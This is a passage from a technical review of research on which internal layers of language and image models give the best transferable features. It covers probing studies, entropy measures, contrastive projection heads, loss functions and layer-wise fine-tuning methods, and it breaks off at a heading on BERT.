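Skean and colleagues explain the advantage with *matrix-based entropy*, a relative of effective rank. Put the token vectors of one prompt into a matrix Z, with one row per token, and take its singular values σᵢ. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Low entropy means that the tokens lie mostly along a few directions. The difference from effective rank is that the singular values are squared before scaling, which gives the largest ones more weight. For the earlier spectrum with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the exponential of this entropy is about 2.28, against an effective rank of 3.36. (A theorem in the study has the inequality the other way round. Squaring can only concentrate the shares, so the exponential of the entropy can't exceed the effective rank.)

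In Pythia, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. The drop grows over training and with model size. Skean and colleagues infer that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail but keep the information that matters, which makes them the best source of features. They trace most of the drop to the points where a block adds its output to the residual stream.

The main problem with the compression explanation is that intermediate layers also beat the last one in models without a dip in entropy. BERT's entropy stays high at all depths, and Mamba's is fairly flat. Compression may contribute to Pythia's peak, but it can't be the general cause.

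The correlations are also less convincing than they appear. Skean and colleagues found strong associations between entropy and task performance across Pythia's layers. But both quantities change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves over a couple of dozen layers will often be associated whether or not one causes the other. In their earlier study, they compared entropy with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They found a correlation of −0.43 in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and none in Mamba2 8B, and took this as a sign that Llama 3 compresses information better. However, Mamba2 scored 26.8% on questions with four options, which is close to guessing, so there was almost no real performance for entropy to correlate with.

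The theory doesn't settle whether high or low entropy should be better. The dip suggests that lower entropy helps, but one of the study's theorems links higher entropy across prompts to better resistance to small changes in the text. The best layer may balance the two, but the theory doesn't specify where that balance lies. When Batra and colleagues used entropy alone to choose a layer, the result was 0.29 points worse than using the last layer. They tested only BERT-like models, where Skean and colleagues wouldn't expect much compression, so the result is stronger evidence against entropy as a selection rule than against Skean and colleagues' account of Pythia.

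Other measures of spread give conflicting results for the middle layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-8B's representations occupy fewer dimensions in its middle layers while it works through maths problems. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 brain-imaging studies, including one in which middle layers build higher-dimensional representations as training proceeds. The studies measure different sets of vectors (the tokens of one prompt, or vectors collected across many texts), so both findings could be right, and "compression" would then refer to several different things.

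### Inside the blocks of larger models

Odonnat and colleagues extended their study of image models to nine language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, three each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, averaged the token vectors, and probed the same eight places in every block, which took more than 54,000 evaluations. They chose one place per model for all 24 tasks, so chance affected the choice less than if they had chosen a layer for each task.

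In the image models, the best place to probe was usually the feedforward activation, often in the last block. In eight of the nine language models, it was the output of the second normalisation, just before a block's feedforward part, and it was always in an intermediate block. The best depth was about 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which suggested a fixed rule of probing the second normalisation at 60% depth. The table gives the accuracy of a probe on the last block's residual stream and the gain in points from three alternatives.

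| Model | Last residual stream | Residual stream at 60% | Second normalisation at 60% | Best place anywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
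| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The rule gains 2.44 points on average, or 86% of the possible gain, while the residual stream at the same depth gains about 0.5 points. Even the best residual stream in each model recovers only 39.3% of the possible gain, so a sweep that treats each block as a single unit misses most of the benefit in these models.

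The large gains need both an intermediate depth and the right place in the block. Normalisation alone isn't enough, since in all but one model, probing the best place inside the last block gained no more than probing the best residual stream.

Normalisation does little more than rescale each token's vector to a standard size and apply learned weights to its channels, so the gain from it is surprising at first. The gain may come from the pooling. In a plain average, a token whose vector is ten times longer than the others counts ten times as much. Normalising first gives the tokens more equal weight, which a linear probe can't do after the averaging. If this is the reason, the normalised layer doesn't contain more information than the residual stream, and the gain would shrink with a pooling rule that already limits the influence of long vectors.

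On this benchmark, the frozen 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with the rule matches GritLM-7B, a larger model trained to produce text vectors. The gain from the rule rises with model size within each family. The rule beat the last residual stream in 77.8% of the 216 pairs of model and task. Odonnat and colleagues chose the rule after seeing these results, as they did with their rule for image models, so the recovery figure is probably a little too high.

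### What moves the best layer

Batra and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions, probing 25 models on 13 datasets that cover classification, judging pairs of sentences, rating how similar two sentences are, and multiple-choice questions. Most of the models are encoders like BERT, but they also include some encoder-decoder models, four left-to-right models and one state-space model. They recorded the best layer in 617 runs, each a combination of model, dataset, pooling rule and type of probe. The table divides each network into thirds.

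| Task | Best layer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| Multiple choice | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |

The middle third is rarely the best place for classification. This seems to contradict Odonnat and colleagues, but the two studies don't overlap here because Batra and colleagues didn't test left-to-right models on classification. The even split for multiple choice is roughly what noise would produce if all the layers were equally good.

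Pooling had a large effect on which layer was best. With averaged token vectors, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. With the vector of one special summary token, it was in the last third in 66.8%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because Batra and colleagues used averaging only for classification, but the difference holds within classification too. Across all tasks, only 27 runs with the summary token had their best layer in the first third, so at most about a quarter of its 107 classification runs did.

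This makes sense if the summary token starts with no information about the text and must collect it through attention, layer by layer. The average of the word vectors already describes the text before the first block, since a message containing "refund" and "card" is probably about banking. An early peak may therefore partly mean that word choice alone is enough for the task.

Pretraining also shifted the peak. The median best layer was 17% of the way through the encoder-decoder models, 54% in the left-to-right models and 73% in the encoders. For the same kind of model, changing only the pooling could move the peak a long way. Sentence encoders, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors, peaked at a median depth of 8% with averaging and 83% with the last token's vector.

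The position of the best layer can be misleading when scores are nearly flat across layers. For left-to-right models on multiple-choice questions, the best layer was in the first third of the network in only 45.8% of runs, but in every run some layer in that third scored within one point of the best. Someone who wants a smaller backbone could remove the layers after that one and lose very little.

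### Choosing a layer without labels

A labelled sweep finds the best layer for a task but needs labelled examples, which are often what the user lacks. Batra and colleagues therefore built the *Stable Geometry Index*, which scores each layer from the representations of unlabelled texts. It adds four terms:

G = R + C + S + P

| Term | What it measures | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R, residual | How badly a simple power law fits the singular values | 1 |
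| C, capacity | Effective rank | 2 |
| S, stability | A small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, and a high local dimension | about 3 |
| P, depth | Relative depth d, through d⁴(1 − d) | 1 |

The method rescales each measurement across the layers of one model, so that the worst layer scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then chooses the layer with the highest total. Singular values that follow a power law fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Batra and colleagues found that departures from that line were a useful sign of a good layer. The local dimension comes from comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

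The depth term is a fixed preference based on earlier probing studies and does not depend on geometry. It peaks at d = 0.8 and is always zero at the last layer, where d = 1, so the index is biased against the last layer regardless of the data.

The main test covered 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, pooling and probe. The layer chosen by the index beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54), out of a possible 3.00. It was one of the three best layers 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the last layer. The gain in points was more than twice that of effective rank alone.

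Capacity was the most important term, and removing it cut the gain to zero. Without the depth term, the gain was still 0.73, so the built-in preference for late-middle layers accounts for only part of the result. But Batra and colleagues compared these variants on the same 383 combinations they used for the headline figure, so the index might do somewhat worse on new data.

In a smaller test on four larger models, the gains over the last layer were 5.11 points for DeBERTa-v3-large, 4.96 for Mamba-2.8B, 2.78 for XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.89 for Qwen3.5-4B, the newest open-weight model in any of these studies. The Qwen figure comes from only six evaluations.

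For smaller left-to-right models, the index gained only 0.11 points, while the best possible choice would have gained about 1.6. The index therefore works mainly on encoders, and the 60% rule has more evidence behind it for left-to-right models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Odonnat and colleagues measured that rule only on classification, and Batra and colleagues tested left-to-right models only on multiple choice, so neither result shows how the two methods compare on the same task.

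### What the last layers do instead

The usual explanation for the weak last layer is that it prepares the next token. A left-to-right model computes

P(next token = y) = softmax(h · u_y)

where h is the vector after the last block (and a final normalisation), and u_y is the output layer's vector for token y. The training loss acts on h through this formula, so h has to point towards likely next words. It doesn't have to describe the text so far.

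Two film reviews, one glowing and one scathing, might both break off after "I saw it last". The next word is probably "night" or "week" in both. The last-layer vectors for the two reviews can therefore be almost the same and still predict the word well, even though a sentiment classifier needs different vectors to tell the reviews apart.

Earlier blocks also help the model process later words, because attention in each block reads the vectors that earlier words had on entering it. These vectors can help predict words much further on, so training encourages them to retain the topic, the tone and the people mentioned. Only the output layer uses the last block's output.

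Liu and colleagues ran an early test by treating word prediction as another probing task. They froze each layer of three versions of ELMo and trained a new output layer to predict the neighbouring words from it. In the recurrent versions, higher layers were better at predicting words and worse on the linguistic probes. In the transformer version, the top layer was also best at prediction, but the middle layers followed no steady trend. They concluded that layers trade off general features against features specific to the training task. Each model had only two to six layers, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

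Later work on larger models has found similar results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of whether models store concepts as directions in their vectors. Probes for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, while probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through. Researchers have also proved that next-word training should make concepts such as gender linear, but Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs use the formula above and so apply only to the last layer. Those concepts are pairs of possible next words, such as "king" and "queen", so the last layer could represent them cleanly and still be a poor place to detect the tone of a review.

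Zhang and colleagues looked for the change from words to more abstract features. They wrote short sequences that follow a pattern, such as ABBA, using two sets of words with no overlap. One set might give "cat dog dog cat" and the other "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to identify the pattern from one set and tested it on the other, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising words. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where a separate probe for the identity of the words did worse.

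Their probes read what each layer adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. The result therefore shows that middle layers add information about patterns and less about particular words, though word information from earlier layers may well remain in the stream. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, they disabled attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a block. Disabling the heads that combine information, which they had found mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, hurt reasoning more than disabling heads at random. Disabling heads that mainly preserve information hurt it least.

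Multilingual models allow a more direct test of the last layers, because the language of the next word can change while the content stays the same. In Lasbordes and colleagues' layer swaps, the French version of Qwen3-8B switched language when the transplanted window reached past layer 22. The later layers therefore help to decide the output language, as expected if they prepare the next token. In the same architecture, 60% depth is layer 21, which is encouragingly close to that boundary. But swaps measure which layers are interchangeable, while probes measure which are easy to read, so the two depths may not match in other models.

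If this account is right, the last layer should do relatively well on tasks that resemble predicting the next words. Choosing the best answer to a question is fairly close to that. In Batra and colleagues' study, the best layer beat the last by only 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions, compared with about 5 points on classification. But most of the models in that study were small, and the layers may have scored alike because none could answer the questions well. In the six evaluations of Qwen3.5-4B, which also used multiple-choice questions, the best layer beat the last by 3.8 points.

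## How the training objective shifts the best layer

If the last blocks of a language model make poor features because training shapes them to predict the next token, a different training objective should change which layer transfers best. Researchers have tested this mainly on image models, by changing the objective and measuring how well each layer transfers.

### Layers that exist only for training

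In *contrastive learning*, a network learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of them. SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes two copies of every image in a batch, each with its own random crop, colour distortion and blur. A backbone f (a ResNet) turns a copy x into a representation h, and a *projection head* g, a small fully connected network, turns h into another vector z:

h = f(x), z = g(h)

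A batch of N images gives 2N copies. If copies i and j come from the same image, their loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], summing over every k except i

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a temperature. This amounts to a classifier that has to pick a copy's partner out of all the other copies in the batch. After training, practitioners throw g away and use h.

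In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a three-layer head, then fitted linear probes to the backbone's output and to each layer of the head. All of these have 2,048 features, so width can't explain the differences. For self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, the probe on the backbone was up to about 30 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the probe on the last head layer. When they trained the same network on ImageNet's labels, the probe on the last head layer was clearly more accurate.

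The usual explanation is that the loss pushes z to ignore everything the alterations change. If two copies of a flower differ in colour, z matches them best by carrying little colour, although a classifier for flower species may need it. The layers below the head are under less pressure to drop it. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) supports this by reconstructing images from the features before and after the head. The features before it gave better reconstructions. Bordes and colleagues did something similar with a generative model. Its images of a golden retriever kept the breed when generated from the backbone's features, but lost it when generated from those of the last head layers.

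They also rendered artificial scenes in which they controlled the rotation of an object, the colour of the floor, and the colour and position of a spotlight. After SimCLR training, the best layer within a single network depended on the property being predicted. A probe predicted rotation best from the fourth block of the backbone and the spotlight's colour best from the third.

The best layer to transfer from isn't always the backbone's output, just below the projection head. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), which introduced SimCLRv2, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used a three-layer head and kept its first layer when fine-tuning. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, fewer than 13 images per class, this improved accuracy by as much as 14% in relative terms over the original SimCLR's two-layer head, which is discarded entirely. With all the labels,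 they fine-tuned from the backbone's output. Because keeping the first head layer is the same as giving the backbone one more layer and the head one fewer, as they point out, the line between "backbone" and "projection head" is a matter of naming.

### When discarding layers doesn't help

Bordes and colleagues suspected that the head matters because SimCLR's training task differs from the classification task that follows. To test this, they kept the architecture, the loss formula and the ImageNet images, and changed only which pairs of images count as a match:

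1. Two altered copies of the same image, as in ordinary SimCLR.
2. Two images that an already trained self-supervised model places close together.
3. Two images with the same ImageNet label.

With ordinary pairs, the backbone beat the last head layer. Pairs of neighbouring images narrowed the gap on several target tasks. With label pairs, the last head layer was much better on ImageNet, and there was no reason to discard any layers. Little else changed between these networks, so the results are strong evidence that the objective alone can move the best layer.

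The best layer still depends on the target task. In a network trained with a head on ImageNet labels, the last head layer was best for ImageNet, but the second head layer was best for recognising scenes and for CLEVR, a set of rendered images of simple shapes. When the network was trained on 250 random ImageNet classes and tested on others, the best layer moved back to around the start of the head.

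In supervised networks, the best layer usually moves towards the input as targets get further from the training task. With SimCLR, the backbone's output was best for ImageNet, but the first head layer, which comes later, was best for the less familiar satellite images and CLEVR. SimCLR never trained on ImageNet's classes, though, so classifying them is a new task for it too, and it isn't obvious which of these targets should count as the furthest.

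Taking features from too early a layer can also hurt performance. Bordes and colleagues tested the supervised network on corrupted ImageNet images, where a lower error score is better. The last head layer scored 59.0. Removing two layers, which leaves the first head layer, improved the score slightly to 58.0, but removing the third, which leaves only the backbone, worsened it to 63.3.

The optimiser also affected how much accuracy varied between layers. A supervised network trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation overfitted, and all of its last layers gave similar accuracy. A better-regularised network with the same architecture and labels showed large differences between layers.

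### Losses that separate classes more sharply

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested less drastic changes to the objective in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. All nine reward the network for scoring the right class highest, but they differ in how they stop the scores from growing without limit. For example, label smoothing moves a little of the target probability onto the wrong classes, and cosine softmax scores each class using only the angle between the feature vector and that class's weights.

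They measured how tightly the penultimate layer groups each class with

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average over all images. A value of 1 means that every class has collapsed to a single direction. The table shows five of the nine losses. The "frozen" columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier on penultimate features.

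| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Car models, frozen | Car models, fine-tuned | Pet breeds, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 84.7 |

Of the losses compared, plain softmax has the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best frozen features for cars. Compared with plain softmax, cosine softmax is 0.9 points more accurate on ImageNet and 23.6 points less accurate on cars. Across the losses, the rank correlation between R² and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

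The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and lowered the accuracy of frozen features on cars from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it further to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, while class separation (R²) rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%. Past a certain point, then, separating the classes further harms transfer without improving accuracy on the source task. Masarczyk and colleagues later found that high softmax temperatures led to strong compression, which is consistent with this result.

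The pet dataset is an exception because 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe the sharper features as overfitted to ImageNet's classes, not to its images. When they discarded the output layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the networks with more sharply separated classes did best.

To find where in the network the losses make a difference, they compared layers using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For n images, let K be the n × n table of covariances between the images' vectors at one layer, and K′ the same table for a layer of another network. Then

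CKA = (K · K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The value is 1 if both layers arrange the images in the same way, even if their individual features are different. Networks with different losses had similar representations through most of their depth. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about block 13 of 16.

This would explain why the choice of loss hardly matters after fine-tuning, which changes late layers substantially. When all layers were trained, the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points on average across eight target tasks, but cosine softmax still lost 6.5 points on a set of scene photographs. The study's frozen transfer scores come only from the penultimate layer. They show that this layer transfers worse as classes become more sharply separated, and the CKA results suggest that taking features from before block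 13 would avoid the damage, but the study doesn't measure how far the best layer moves.

### The Perception Encoder

*Perception Encoder* is a much larger test of contrastive training. Its main model is a vision transformer with 50 blocks and 1.9 billion parameters, trained to match 5.4 billion images with their captions and then 22 million videos with theirs. The loss is computed from one vector per image, so it doesn't directly reward the model for recording where things are.

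The researchers froze this and other models and tested every layer on three tasks that depend on location: tracking objects through a video, labelling each pixel by object type, and estimating depth. Each cell gives the best layer's score, that layer's number, and the last layer's score. Lower scores are better for depth.

| Model | Tracking | Pixel labels | Depth error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
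| AIMv2 3B | 54.7 (13 of 24), last 29.3 | 41.6 (20), last 31.9 | 0.311 (16), last 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5 (40 of 40), last 58.5 | 48.7 (37), last 48.4 | 0.279 (27), last 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder | 56.8 (32 of 50), last 42.8 | 41.5 (44), last 38.6 | 0.249 (39), last 0.309 |
| Perception Encoder, after spatial alignment | 61.5 (50 of 50), last 61.5 | 49.3 (49), last 48.9 | 0.262 (46), last 0.275 |

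DINOv2 learns spatial correspondences directly, and its last layer is its best or close to it on every task. The Perception Encoder's last layer performs well below its best layer, especially on tracking.

The researchers traced the tracking result to a change in how patches attend to each other. Up to layer 32, each image patch attends mostly to nearby patches. At layer 33, a few background patches abruptly become *global tokens*, which every other patch attends to. The tracking test has no trained parts and only matches similar patches between frames, so it can't use global information and does worse as local information fades. Tasks with a trained decoder can use the global tokens, and their performance peaks at later layers. The researchers therefore treat the last 18 layers as a decoder for the contrastive objective.

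To see how training had produced these features, they repeated the layer sweep on a series of 24-block models, each with one more change to the training recipe. Together, the changes improved the best layer's score on object detection by almost 10 points. Gradually increasing the image resolution and adding an attention-based pooling block both moved the best layer deeper. A larger batch and a different optimiser, which helped the model fit the contrastive loss, did not improve the detection features. The last layer's score stopped improving early in the series, so anyone who tested only that layer would have missed most of the progress. (They swept only every second layer, and each change came on top of the earlier ones, so the sizes of the individual shifts are approximate.)

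They then moved the good features to the end of the network by training it further, which they call *alignment*. For language tasks, they connected the encoder to Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and trained the two together on 70 million images, documents and videos with text. They first ran a smaller trial with the language model connected at three different layers. Layer 47 averaged 78.1 over four kinds of task, against 75.9 for layer 50 and 76.9 for layer 41. Most of its advantage over layer 50 was in reading documents and charts (65.9 against 56.6). Layer 50 was slightly better at captioning, the task closest to the original training. They therefore discarded the last three layers, and after the full training the new last layer was the best in every category. This included locating objects from a description, which the extra training data did not cover, so that ability probably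 came from the middle layers.

For spatial tasks, the last layer was trained to reproduce the model's own frozen layer 41, and a second target from a model that outlines objects was added to restore local detail. As the table shows, the last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5. Its depth error fell from 0.309 to 0.275, which is still worse than the 0.249 that the original model reaches at layer 39.

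### Reconstruction and brain images

An objective that rewards keeping information doesn't necessarily make the last layer general. Germani, Fromont and Maumet (2022), in *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on 22,772 maps of human brain activity. They then added an output layer to the compressing half, which has five convolutional layers, and trained it to identify which of 23 experimental conditions had produced a map. The smallest version of this task used 1,150 maps from 50 people.

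| Copied layers that stay frozen | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (all fine-tuned) | 87.0% |
| First 2 | 86.7% |
| First 3 | 86.8% |
| First 4 | 86.1% |
| All 5 | 80.4% |

Freezing two to four layers barely reduced performance, while freezing the fifth reduced it by about six points, with standard errors of 0.5 to 1 point. Germani and colleagues conclude that the first four layers are general, while the fifth needs features specific to classification, which differ from those it learned for reconstruction. A second experiment, in which they copied only some of the layers and trained the whole network, supports this conclusion. Copying four layers gave 86.6%, and copying the fifth added only 0.4 points.

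But freezing all five layers leaves only a linear output layer to train, whereas freezing four also leaves a convolutional layer. Part of the drop may come from this lost flexibility, and the study has no same-task control like BnB to show how much. The four-layer autoencoder rebuilt maps more accurately but was the worse starting point for classification. As with Kornblith and colleagues' losses, a better score on the source task did not mean better features for the target.

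### Objective or architecture?

In a given architecture, the objective largely determines what the late layers do and has little effect on the early ones. The two experiments that changed little besides the objective both support this. Changing SimCLR's matching pairs moved the best layer from one end of a three-layer head to the other, and changing the classification loss altered only the last third of ResNet-50. However, Kornblith and colleagues' nine classification losses all used the same labels, and objectives that differ more may also affect earlier layers. AIMv2, which learns to generate patches and text, gives its best tracking results from layer 13 of 24.

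Architecture and size also affect which layer is best. In the tests above, DINOv2 estimated depth best from layer 23 in its 24-block version and from layer 27 in its 40-block version. The Perception Encoder's pooling block moved the best layer without any change to the loss, and *Perception Encoder* cites evidence that global tokens appear in all modern vision transformers above a certain size. The number of classes and the augmentation also matter, as Harun and colleagues found for tunnels.

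Comparisons between published models mix the effects of all these causes. AIMv2 3B and DINOv2-g differ in objective, but also in depth, parameter count (2.7 billion against 1.1 billion) and number of training images (7.2 billion against 145 million). Odonnat and colleagues' comparison of four model families has the same problem. The best layer also depends on how researchers read out the features. The Perception Encoder's best layer ranges from 32 to 44 across three spatial tasks, a gap as wide as many of the differences between models. Finding that a published model's best layer is in the middle is therefore useful to people who want to use that model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the training objective.

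## Experiments on which layers to freeze, retrain or combine

Probes and rank measurements describe a network before anyone adapts it. People who adapt one care about its accuracy afterwards, which depends on which layers they retrain, which they freeze and which the new head reads. The layer-copying experiments always retrained everything above the cut, but people can also retrain layers elsewhere in the network and let the head read several layers.

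### Retraining one block at a time

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, adapted image classifiers to small labelled datasets that kept the source task's classes. The original output layer could therefore stay in place, which let them train any single block and freeze everything else, including the layers above it. Most of their networks were ResNets with three or four convolutional blocks and an output layer. They tested three kinds of change:

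- **Inputs.** The target images have noise, blur or other corruption.
- **Features.** The classes are the same but their members differ, so "vegetables" covers different vegetables.
- **Outputs.** The images are the same but their relation to the labels changes. In CIFAR-Flip, label y becomes 9 − y. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a background or a person's gender stops predicting the label.

| Target data | What changed | All layers retrained | Best single block | Which block |
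| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Inputs | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Inputs | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 (animals) | Features | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 (objects and animals) | Features | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Outputs | 85.9 | 93.8 | Output layer |
| Waterbirds | Outputs | 88.0 | 89.9 | Output layer |
| CelebA | Outputs | 82.2 | 86.2 | Output layer |

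The block was chosen using held-out target images, so the comparison is fair, but several of the gains are small. The gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of target images grew, which makes sense if freezing mainly prevents overfitting.

A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is retrained. Let f(x) = v · φ(Bx), where φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose the target inputs are Ax for some invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Retraining only v may not work, because the labels may not be a linear function of φ(BAx). If instead the inputs stay the same and every label changes sign, replacing v with −v solves the problem. Retraining only B can't solve it if the weights in v are all positive, because the output can then never be negative.

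Lee and colleagues also damaged one part of a CIFAR-10 network by adding noise to that part's weights, then compared retraining each part alone with retraining all layers. When the first block was damaged, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining all layers and 33.7% for retraining the output layer. Retraining a part other than the damaged one left accuracy below 70%, except that retraining the third block restored accuracy to 92.0% when the output layer was damaged. Retraining the output layer when the third block was damaged reached only 62.0%.

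The results on a vision transformer were similar. On medical images from different hospitals, retraining only the first embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for retraining all layers. On satellite images from different regions, retraining the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers. The team's explanation is that lighting differs between hospitals and buildings differ between regions. This is plausible, but it is easier to classify a shift after seeing which block worked.

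Trying every block takes one training run per block. A method that needs only one run in total scales each weight matrix's learning rate by the size of its gradient divided by the size of the matrix. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7% accuracy, well below the 93.8% from retraining the output layer.

The choice of layers matters even more when the target images have no labels. One test updated the network on each corrupted ImageNet image to make its predictions more confident, and carried the updates over to the next image. Updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating all layers reduced it to 1.8%.

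### Retraining only the output layer

The Waterbirds and CelebA results agree with earlier work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), who trained a classifier in the usual way on data with a misleading cue, then replaced its output layer with one fitted on a small set in which the cue didn't predict the label (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples.

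| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words such as "no" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of groups of people | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

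Average accuracy fell because the misleading cue helps on the common examples. The large gains for the worst groups mean that the frozen layers had already learned the right features. The researchers also trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst group, but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its output layer gave too much weight to the background.

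A new output layer can't always fix the problem, however. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a network classifies by shape when an image's shape and texture conflict. Retraining the output layer of an ImageNet network on images without their normal textures raised this rate from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Using medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a retrained output layer can still rely on spurious cues.

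### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

A head built for new classes normally starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that training all layers at once while the head is still random can damage features that were already good.

They analysed a linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the head. With squared error, the gradient for B from one training example is

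2 (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

Because of the factor v, a wrong head causes wrong updates to the features. The factor xᵀ restricts those updates to input directions that occur in the training data.

For example, suppose a network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which its head multiplies by v, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. If b₁ = b₂ = 1, the feature is already perfect and the correct head is v = 1. Suppose also that x₂ is always zero in the training data. Training the head alone gives v = 1, which is correct for every input. If v starts at 2 and the feature and head train together in very small steps, v and b₁ shrink until their product is 1, at about v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55. The network now fits its training data exactly, but b₂ is still 1, so it predicts 1.82 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

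Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above zero throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't remove it. To avoid this, they train the head first and then all the layers. In the example, v is then already 1 when b₁ starts training, so the error is zero and the weights don't change.

The experiments on real networks compared the three methods on ten pairs of datasets. In one pair, the network is trained on sketches of objects and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. "In-distribution" here means images like those used to adapt the network.

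| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train all layers from a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the head, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On the sketches, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% out of distribution, while training only the head scored 79.7%. Training only the head did better on eight of the ten pairs, and the other two were built to resemble the original data closely. Full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are worse.

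The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. The theory predicts that features move more for images like the training data than for others, but on a dataset of animals, the average movement was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of only 11%. The evidence for the prediction about the head was much stronger, since training the head first cut the movement to 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones.

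### Which layers of BERT have to change

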